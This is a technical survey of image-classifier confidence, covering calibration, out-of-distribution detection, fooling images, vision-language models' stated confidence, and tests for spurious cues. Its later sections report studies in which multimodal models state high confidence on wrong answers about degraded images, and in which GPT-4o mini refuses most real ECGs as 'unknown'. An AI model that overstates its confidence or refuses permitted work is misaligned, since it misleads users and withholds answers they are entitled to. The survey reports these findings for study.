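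The textures probably work by lowering the classifier's confidence on every image, because a single temperature cannot lower it on textures without also lowering it on foxes. This improves calibration where the classifier would otherwise be overconfident, but worsens it where the scores were already right. Consistent with this, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones. They also found that textures tended to worsen the calibration of ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, and that it was better to calibrate each model without textures before averaging.

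The two 2025 studies seem to disagree about whether correcting the scores helps on unfamiliar images. Hekler and colleagues warn that it can do harm, while Roschewitz and colleagues found that a correction fitted with textures improved even the models built on foundation models. The disagreement probably comes largely from whether the models were underconfident or overconfident to begin with. Correction raises an underconfident network's scores, which backfires when accuracy drops, but it lowers an overconfident network's scores, which still helps. Fitting with textures also tends to lower the scores, and the first study did not use them. In both studies, a good ECE on familiar photographs did not guarantee a good one on other images.

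### Confidence stated in words

Multimodal models such as GPT and Claude can answer questions about images, and users can ask them to state their confidence as a percentage. This verbalised confidence is text the model generates, not a softmax value, so it has to be tested separately. If it tracks accuracy, it should fall when the picture becomes hard to see.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images degraded by noise, blur or compression at five levels of severity. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%. As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the expected calibration error (ECE) rose. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported an ear tag with 95% confidence. With noise added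 to the image, it reported nothing unusual, still with 95% confidence.

The models did worst at counting. When asked for ranges that should contain the true number 95% of the time, they usually gave ranges that contained it less than 25% of the time. GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE on the other questions, perhaps partly because it refused to answer more often and the calculation leaves out refusals. The study used only 78 questions, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

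Two 2026 studies used small open models, which made it possible to compare the stated percentage with an internal measure, the average probability the model gave to the word pieces of its answer. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous asked two models to identify dishes in 100 photographs, with four options for each. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under all 19 conditions. In severe darkness its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%. A temperature fitted on clear photographs worsened the ECE in the dark from 0.650 to 0.756. The other model, SmolVLM, seldom gave a percentage at all.

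The 22% needs some caution, because the same 2-billion-parameter model got 60% right when Ferdous tested it on food photographs with the same darkening in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026). Differences in the prompts or in the scoring of answers may explain the gap. The study also measured how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over clear photographs and 18 kinds of damage. "4-bit" means that the model's weights were stored with less precision to save memory.

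| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The larger model's internal probability was good enough to use in practice. Ferdous set a threshold at which the model would answer 90% of the clear photographs and kept it for the damaged ones. The model answered only 39% of the darkest photographs but made no errors above the threshold. The small 4-bit model gave wrong answers above the threshold on 12% of all photographs with severe glare. These figures come from 100 photographs per condition, and accurate models make few errors on which to test whether the probability separates right answers from wrong ones.

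Stated confidence is also weak when an image is ambiguous rather than damaged. On a set of misleading pictures, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, measured AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.50 for the stated confidence of two models. Adding slight noise to the picture several times and measuring how much the answers varied gave AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.67.

Training a model to state better-calibrated percentages may not solve the problem. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B and a version trained for calibration on maths problems with pictures. The researchers replaced the model's written description of the picture with a different one and checked whether its confidence changed. The confidence hardly changed in about 40% of cases for the original model and in 82% to 90% for the calibrated version. Hiding part of the model's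 reasoning lowered its confidence modestly, but hiding all of it raised the confidence again. Yang and colleagues point out that a model could achieve a low ECE just by learning how often it is right on problems of each difficulty.

These studies cover small models and older commercial ones, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Calibrated scores without recognition

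An extreme case illustrates the possibility that Yang and colleagues describe. Suppose 99% of the pictures from a camera outside a den show a fox. A program that reports "fox, 99%" for every picture without opening the files will be right 99 times in 100, so its ECE is zero even though it recognises nothing.

One of Ferdous's results comes close to this. The full-precision 2-billion-parameter model stated a confidence of about 90% almost every time and was right about 90% of the time. Its stated confidence therefore had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of its internal probability. Unlike the program at the den, the model did identify the dishes, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56, so it carried almost no information about which answers were wrong.

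The program at the den would fail an AUROC test with a score of 0.5, but a classifier that responds only to snow can be calibrated and also pass that test. Suppose another camera takes 10,000 pictures. Snow is visible in 1,000 of them, and 990 of those show a fox. Of the 9,000 without snow, 90 show a fox. The classifier gives "fox" a confidence of 99% when it finds snow and 1% when it does not.

| | Pictures | With a fox | Score for "fox" |
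|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| No snow | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |

The classifier gives every answer with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its "fox" score also ranks pictures well, with an AUROC of about 0.96 for telling pictures with foxes from the rest.

In a valley where deer also cross the snow and only half of the snowy pictures show a fox, the same classifier would still label every snowy picture "fox" with 99% confidence, and it would be right half the time. Temperature scaling at the first camera could not have prevented this, because the scores there needed no correction.

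Both examples follow from a general fact. Let c(x) be any cue that a program extracts from an image x, such as the presence of snow, the shape of the animal, or nothing at all. If the program's score is P(fox | c(x)), the true share of foxes among images in a collection with the same cue, then the score is calibrated on that collection, meaning that a share p of the images that score p show a fox. Calibration therefore does not show whether a classifier uses the fox or the snow.

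A classifier that does respond to foxes can also be poorly calibrated. Doubling all the logits of a calibrated one would spoil its calibration without changing any of its answers.

### One image with a high score

Even on the right collection, calibration describes an average. Suppose the top bin holds 10,000 photographs with an average confidence of 98%, and 98% of the answers are right. The 200 wrong answers could include the 50 with the highest confidence. Someone who picked the most confident answer would then get a wrong one, even though the bin has no calibration gap.

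If a classifier were perfectly calibrated at every exact score, its label for a photograph from the same collection with a 99.9% score would have a 99.9% chance of being right, even if the photograph was chosen for that score. But nobody can check calibration that finely with a limited number of photographs. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrates its classifiers by temperature scaling before searching for confident mistakes, so that poor calibration does not explain the mistakes it finds.

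Fooling images come from outside the collection, and a calibration test would hardly detect them. Adding one image of static that scores 99.99% to a test set of 50,000 photographs can change the ECE by only about 0.00002. An optimiser can often reach such a score without a fox in the image, so we can't use the share of foxes among high-scoring photographs to judge what an optimised image shows.

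## Confidence on unfamiliar images, and attempts to detect them

In many networks, confidence rises once an input is far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that it then almost always approaches 100%. A classifier would be safer to use beyond its test photographs if its confidence instead fell on every out-of-distribution image, meaning any image unlike its training data.

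### Why confidence grows with distance

The theorem covers networks, such as ResNet-50, that are built from convolutions, pooling and ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero). Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The regions are also convex, so a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

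Multiplying every value of an image by a growing number α moves the image along a ray, a straight line that starts at the origin, where every value is 0. A straight line between two points in the same region stays inside that region, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows.

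Suppose that in this last region the logit for "fox" is 0.5α + 1 and the logit for "badger" is 0.2α + 2. At α = 10 the logits are 6 and 4, and the confidence in "fox" is 88%. At α = 30 they are 16 and 8, and the confidence is 99.97%. As α grows, the constants matter less and the confidence in the label whose logit grows fastest approaches 100%, whether or not the image contains that animal.

The argument fails if labels tie for the fastest growth. Hein and colleagues show that this almost never happens unless two labels have identical pixel weights in the region, and they find such a match hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. With a temperature of 2, confidence is 98% at α = 30 and reaches 99.97% at about α = 57.

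Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and the ray soon leaves it. To see how much this matters, they scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor required was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

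Reducing every value above 1 to 1 then turned the results back into valid images. With a factor of 8.1, this leaves about 88% of the values at their maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered specks. The ordinary networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. The method behind the theorem evidently also works within the limits of real images, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

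The theorem does not apply to some networks. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each input, keeps the logits bounded, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. Vision transformers use layer normalisation. But networks with bounded logits can still be highly confident on strange images. A bounded logit can be large enough for 99% confidence, and the transformer ViT-B/16 was no harder to fool with static than AlexNet.

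An older design, the radial basis function network, does lose confidence with distance. It compares an input with stored training examples, and each example's contribution to the logits is proportional to exp(−γd²), where d is its distance from the input and γ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks. Suppose γ is 1, one stored fox gives "fox" a logit of 4 exp(−d²), and "badger" stays at 0. The confidence in "fox" is 98% at a distance of 0, 81% at 1 and 52% at 2. Far from every stored example, all labels become equally likely.

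Hein and colleagues say that obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks is a very important open problem. Measuring distance in pixel values would work poorly for photographs, since moving a fox slightly to one side can change most of the pixels.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Training might lower confidence on strange inputs if the architecture does not. Hein and colleagues tried two training methods. In the first, called CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the training penalises high confidence on them. The noise images are made by blurring either random pixel values or shuffled photographs.

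The second method, ACET, resembles adversarial training. Before each update, the program searches for the version of each noise image that gets the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network then learns to give that version low confidence. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Because CIFAR-10 has ten labels, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

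| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

CEDA removed the high confidence on noise images, but a short search near those images found others with high confidence. Retraining on fooling images had failed in much the same way with digits. ACET withstood the search, even though the search ran for 200 steps at test time and only 40 in training. Neither method lowered accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.9% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.4% with ACET.

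The last two rows show that little of this carries over to photographs of other things. Training the network to give low confidence on noise did not lower its confidence on classrooms, which share edges, colours and textures with its training photographs. Results were better for the network trained on house numbers, whose average confidence on classrooms fell from 72% to 15% with ACET. Photographs of rooms are probably easier to tell from house numbers than from the varied scenes in CIFAR-10.

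ACET did not remove the problem the theorem describes, either. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence. When pixel values were clipped to the valid range, the ACET network for house numbers was overconfident on 50.2% of the images, compared with 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and none for the digit network.

Rashid and colleagues obtained a guarantee by changing the end of the network. They add an extra label for "none of these" and calculate its logit from the squares of the features in the second-to-last layer, using only positive weights:

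z_extra = w·G(x)² + b

Here G(x) is the list of features, w holds the weights and b is a constant. The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the features, so the extra one eventually overtakes them. In the fox example, suppose the extra logit is 0.01α² − 5. At α = 60, it and the "fox" logit are both 31. At α = 100, it is 95 and the "fox" logit is 51, so nearly all the confidence goes to "none of these".

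They prove that no ordinary label's confidence can approach 100% as α grows without limit, and that in ReLU networks the extra label almost always ends up with the highest confidence. An extra label with an ordinary logit doesn't guarantee this, because another label's logit may grow faster.

The guarantee applies to inputs that are very far away. At α = 30 in the example, the extra logit is only 4, and the classifier gives "fox" the same confidence as before. For unfamiliar photographs, the method depends on a second training set of photographs that fit none of the labels.

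### Scoring unfamiliarity after training

Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, so most researchers leave it unchanged and add a detector that scores each image and rejects those below a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure the detector's miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that also pass.

The simplest score is the confidence itself, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The energy score uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level. Up to a change of sign, it is

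ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

This score is the logarithm of the sum that Grathwohl and colleagues used to estimate the relative probability of images. It is 4.07 and 1.07 for the two fox photographs that share a confidence of 94%, so a detector based on it can keep the first and reject the second. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) traces the score to a theoretical link between energy and the likelihood of an image. Ordinary training does not establish that link, so the score's usefulness has to be tested.

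A third group of detectors measures how far an image's features are from those of the training photographs. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For each label with average features μ_c, the detector calculates

(e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ

where e holds the image's features and Σ describes how the features vary together within a label. It then takes the smallest result. Dividing by the variation makes a departure count for more in a feature that hardly varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an independent one has 0.1, a difference of 1 adds 1 to the result in the first case and 100 in the second.

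Density models, finally, estimate p(image) with a separate generative model and reject improbable images.

None of these scores is best for every kind of image. For ResNet-50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports miss rates, averaged over three collections, of 51% for confidence, 38% for energy and 63% for Mahalanobis distance. On close-ups of textures, however, Mahalanobis distance missed only 43%, compared with 61% for confidence and 46% for energy. On photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist, Mahalanobis distance missed 74% and energy missed 31%.

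Results also depend on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) used CLIP to tell CIFAR-100 photographs from handwritten digits and missed 0.01% of the digits. When ImageNet was the familiar collection, the detector missed 18% of texture images and 61% of the photographs in NINCO, which show things close to ImageNet's categories but outside them. Researchers call the harder tests near-OOD and the easier ones far-OOD.

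These collections contain no images optimised to pass the detector. On the worst-case noise for CIFAR-10, confidence had an AUROC of 0.035 for the network with ordinary training, which means the network was nearly always more confident about the noise than about the photographs. Energy and feature distance can be calculated from the same network, so an optimiser can follow their gradients too. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples.

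### Why uncertain and distant do not mean unfamiliar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor results on near-OOD tests have a deeper cause than a failure to find the right score. Confidence and energy indicate whether a classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose, and feature distance indicates whether an image produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the training distribution.

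A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar kind of image and confident about an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues trained a small LeNet to tell cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled many of them "truck", with almost the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. In a larger test, networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about images from the "striped" category of a texture collection as about ImageNet photographs, and four scores based on logits did no better than guessing at telling them apart.

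A classifier's confidence can be low on familiar images for good reasons. Many ImageNet photographs show several of the classes it was trained on, so a good classifier divides its confidence between them. Comparing these photographs with ones from outside those classes gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. A detector that rejects low-confidence images will therefore reject many ordinary photographs with two objects in them.

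Feature distance fails for a different reason. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. That task didn't require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues also asked how well any detector could do with a network's existing features. For several ImageNet networks, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the features of both. A real detector has no access to the unfamiliar ones. Even the oracle made errors on difficult collections, and they treat these errors as irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

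They also found that keeping only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular unfamiliar collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others, so someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive cannot choose the right directions in advance.

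### Larger models, outliers and density

Larger networks learn more features, so they should confuse fewer unfamiliar things with familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that they do, but that the improvement with size is slow. With ResNet-50, confidence scores missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of things outside the list. With DINOv2 ViT-G, a very large transformer that learned from internet images, they missed 56%. The average miss rate over 14 models and three collections was 66.5%. Even with DINOv2 ViT-G, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector did worse than the oracle.

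Greater classifier accuracy does not reliably improve detection either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original training recipe, and declined slightly above that. Some recipes that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two photographs, compress the features and so increase the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The loss in detection varied between detectors, and no detector was best for every recipe.

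Another remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly over all labels on a chosen set of outlier photographs. It resembles CEDA, but uses photographs instead of noise. When Li and colleagues tried it with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes that came from other sources or were artificially damaged, because the network had learned to be unsure about images it should still have classified.

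Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, likewise found that outlier exposure did best on the usual small benchmarks but did poorly on larger ones.

Adding an "other" label has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "other" group.

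Measuring a network's uncertainty about its own weights does not solve the problem either, because this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar images got worse with more training photographs and approached that of an ordinary network. The extra photographs had settled how to tell the three labels apart, but not whether an image might show something else.

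Deciding whether an image is unfamiliar requires comparing two probabilities, p(image | familiar) and p(image | unfamiliar). A density model trained on familiar images estimates only the first, and a low value is little evidence that the image is unfamiliar unless the second is higher.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The number −3 has a density of only 0.004 under the familiar curve, but its density under the unfamiliar curve is about 3,000 times lower. The number 1 has a density of 0.24 under both curves. A density model of the familiar numbers therefore rejects −3 before 1, although −3 is almost certainly familiar and 1 is equally likely to be either.

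Even a perfect density model can be affected by differences that nobody cares about. If the training photographs show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with dogs and cats equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector based on density could then score every dog as more unusual than every cat. In one test, the loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did very badly at identifying pictures from a texture collection as unfamiliar. The model could often restore noisy versions of these pictures accurately, although it had never trained on that collection.

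### Replies, and the benchmarks of 2026

The replies to Li and colleagues have mostly accepted the argument but questioned how widely it applies. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle on other data, but also found that the failures on one benchmark arose because its supposedly unfamiliar images mistakenly included a label the network had trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

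*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) agrees that a classifier's uncertainty does not measure the density ratio needed to detect unfamiliar images. It adds that a different score is best for deciding which of the classifier's answers to accept. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise proposes judging mistakes on familiar images together with failures to reject unfamiliar ones.

This is a reasonable answer for many uses. Withholding the label from both a blurred fox and an unlisted wolf does no harm if the operator of a wildlife camera only wants to avoid wrong labels. Someone looking for unlisted species, however, needs to tell the two apart. In classifiers trained with many wrong labels, *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most mistakes on familiar images had low confidence, and that detectors confused these with unfamiliar images. A classifier that confidently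 labels a dog "truck" meets neither goal.

The most demanding recent benchmark comes from ImageNet. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, started with 2,597 photographs, out of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, that had received none of the 1,000 labels in a new round of labelling. Annotators compared each photograph with similar ImageNet categories and kept 655 that clearly showed something else. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The table gives the lowest miss rate among 21 detectors used with EVA-02, a large vision transformer.

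| Unfamiliar images | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Most of these figures are far better than those for older networks, but they somewhat overstate how well detection works, because the researchers picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results. Before training on the 1,000 labels, EVA-02 had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied the photographs in ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues had found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for models with this kind of training, which suggests that the things in the test were no longer entirely unfamiliar to them.

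The 65% figure is harsh, because ImageNet's original annotators had accepted all of these photographs under a wrong label, and more than half show a close relative of what that label names. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 had the best result, 64.4%.

Models that match images with text detected unfamiliar images better when Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave them names for things outside the list of classes. The detector applies softmax to the similarities for all the names, with a temperature of 0.01, and adds up the listed names' share. Suppose "fox" is the only listed name, and a picture of a wolf has a similarity of 0.27 to "fox" and 0.30 to "wolf". If "wolf" is the only extra name, "fox" gets a share of only 5%, and the detector rejects the picture. If the only extra name is "piano", with a similarity of 0.15, "fox" gets more than 99.99%,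 and the detector accepts the picture.

A language model supplied about 20 names closely related to each ImageNet label. With these names, the best model, SigLIP 2, missed 51.3% of the 655 photographs, compared with 71.8% without them. When the researchers gave it the correct names of everything in the test, it missed 6.0%, so SigLIP 2 could evidently distinguish most of these things from the listed ones once it had the right words. This fits Li and colleagues' argument, since the model had lacked information about what lies outside the list.

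### Giving a model permission to refuse

A multimodal model that answers in words can go outside a fixed list of options and say that a picture shows none of them, if its instructions and training lead it to. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested six such models with and without a sentence that allowed the answer "unknown".

Six models were first asked to give photographs covered with noise one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. For a photograph in which a cat had almost disappeared, Llama 3.2 answered "dog" when it had no permission to refuse, while Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini replied that none of the labels applied. All six models answered "unknown" when they were allowed to refuse. Over 1,000 photographs, accuracy without this permission fell as the noise increased. With it, the models refused more of the noisier photographs and were much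 more accurate on those they did label.

In a second test, 1,800 photographs showed something on the list and 1,200 did not. A third test used 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the models had to call normal or abnormal, and 500 drawings of random lines. The prompts in both tests allowed the models to answer "unknown". The table shows how many of the images that did not belong each model refused, and what share of its refusals those images made up.

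| Model | Unlisted things refused | Correct refusals | Random lines refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 71.8% | 99.1% | 30.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.7% | 96.4% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.7% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.6% | 97.6% | 100% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.4% | 96.4% | 100% | 36.0% |

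On everyday objects, the three strongest models refused nearly all the images they should have refused and few others. On ECGs, GPT-4o mini refused all the random lines but also about 890 of the 1,000 real recordings. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-refusal. The prompt allowed "unknown" for a signal the model could not classify, so some of these refusals may have been appropriate because the task was beyond its ability.

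In one example from this test, Qwen2.5 3B was shown a tangle of random lines. Without the permission, it called the picture a normal ECG and described the waves of a regular heartbeat. With the permission, it answered that the picture did not look like an ECG.

The form of the answer affected how often the older models refused. Qwen2 refused only 21.5% of the unlisted things when it had to reply with a label alone, but 91.7% when it had to describe the picture first. GPT-4o mini refused about 97% in both cases.

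Letting the models answer "unknown" hardly helped with galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick grouped 5,000 telescope images by how much volunteers had disagreed when classifying the galaxies by shape. The models made more errors on the disputed galaxies but did not use "unknown" effectively to avoid those errors. Their captions did not reflect the uncertainty either. When the researchers asked for 20 captions of a noisy everyday photograph, the captions varied more as the noise increased, but captions of galaxies varied by the same amount however much the volunteers had disagreed.

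The researchers suggest that the models had learned too little about galaxies to detect ambiguous ones. The results may not hold for the stronger models that have since replaced all six. The study also used random noise and random lines, which were not optimised to make a model identify a particular thing.

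## Testing whether a filter recognises what it flags

To find out whether a filter recognises foxes or only responds to things that accompany them, such as snow, testers have to change pictures and see how the score changes. Good calibration cannot replace this test, and neither can a detector of unfamiliar images, because an empty snowfield may be a familiar image.

### Four tests and what each can miss

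A necessity test removes the fox and keeps the rest of the scene, which should lower the score. Removing the fox cleanly is difficult. A fox-shaped grey patch keeps the animal's outline, and any patch makes the picture unfamiliar, which may itself lower the score. Covering an equally large area elsewhere shows how much of the fall comes from the editing. With a fixed camera, it is better to use a frame from a few minutes later, which often shows the same scene without the fox.

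A sufficiency test keeps only the background of a fox image, or a fragment too small for people to identify. The score should drop. If it stays high, the filter doesn't need the fox to produce a high score, but it may still use the fox when there is one.

An invariance test keeps the fox in a picture and changes the background, the lighting or the texture of the ground. The filter's score should stay about the same. Passing this test alone doesn't show that the filter recognises foxes, because a program that reports "fox, 99%" for every picture would also pass.

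A near-miss test runs the filter on look-alikes of its target, such as ginger cats, which should score low. The look-alikes should come from the place where the filter will be used. A filter for a farm in Wales needs to give local terriers low scores, but its score on Arctic wolves hardly matters.

The table shows why testers need all four. Each of these imaginary filters gives a high score to a fox in snow.

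| What the filter responds to | Snow, fox removed | Scrap of orange fur | Fox on a lawn | Ginger cat in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | High | High | High | High |
| Snow | High | Low | Low | High |
| Orange fur | Low | High | High | High |
| A fox and snow together | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A fox | Low | Low | High | Low |

The filter that needs both a fox and snow fails only the invariance test, which shows a fox on a lawn, so a tester who skipped that test would miss the problem. Passing all four tests does not prove that a filter recognises foxes either, because a filter for fox-shaped things would match the last row and still flag a plush toy.

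Large changes in the logit can also be hard to see in scores near 100%. If a sigmoid score falls from 99.99% to 99%, the logit has halved, from 9.2 to 4.6, but both scores would probably trigger an alert. Testers should record the logits as well as whether the score crossed the threshold.

### Confident answers from a twentieth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a sufficiency test on thousands of photographs. For each one, they looked for a minimal set of pixels that kept the classifier's confidence above a threshold when every other pixel was masked, meaning set to the average value for the whole collection. Starting from the full photograph, the search tries masking each remaining pixel, permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, and repeats. This would take too long on ImageNet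 photographs, so for those they used the gradient to rank the pixels and masked many at a time.

On CIFAR-10, the classifiers needed on average less than 5% of a picture's 1,024 pixels (about 51) to stay at least 99% confident. The table shows accuracy on whole pictures and on fragments of this size. The last column shows the accuracy of new networks that Carter and colleagues trained only on the selected fragments and tested on fragments of other pictures.

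| Network | Whole pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New networks, selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The original networks were slightly more confident about the selected fragments than about the whole pictures. Four people who tried to label 100 such fragments got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people labelling whole pictures.

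It is less clear what the networks do with a whole picture. The search keeps whatever holds the confidence up, like the searches that produce fooling images, and 95% of the result is blank. Fragments found with one ResNet18 worked poorly on other networks, and a second ResNet18 labelled only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues answer that the new networks trained on the fragments could not have learned from them unless they contained real patterns that predict the label.

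The choice of pixels depends on the first network's answer, so the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal that answer even if their colours do not. Random fragments avoid this problem, and networks trained on them reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. That is still five times as good as guessing, so tiny fragments of real photographs do carry usable information, but the figures near 95% probably overstate how much. Painting all the surviving pixels white and training on the result would show how much their positions reveal.

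The ImageNet results are more useful to testers, because some of the fragments suggest a particular cue. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed on average 9.1% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels clustered near the edges of the frame, away from where the object usually is. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. The researchers picked these examples, but each leads directly to a further test, such as showing the classifier a plate without a pizza.

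Carter and colleagues also found that wrong answers depended on smaller fragments than right ones, even though the networks were less confident when they were wrong. Averaging several networks made the fragments larger, as did randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels in training and testing. Blanking lowered ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on damaged ones from 75.1% to 80.4%. This suggests that relying on a few pixels does some harm in practice, though blanking could also help with damaged pictures for other reasons.

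### From a suspected cue to a test

In 2023 Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues looked for misleading cues across ImageNet. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and split the features behind each label's score into separate directions. People then judged whether each direction represented the object or something that accompanies it, using an optimised image, photographs that strongly activated the direction, and heatmaps marking the areas that most influence a score. One direction for "hummingbird" represented the feeder, and one for "freight car" represented graffiti.

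The researchers also collected photographs that contained the cue without the object and checked whether the cue alone triggered the label. Their collection, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, and anyone can run another classifier on it. Because these are real, unedited photographs, a high score cannot be a side effect of masking. However, the collection can only test cues that somebody noticed, and it includes no cues for things outside ImageNet's labels.

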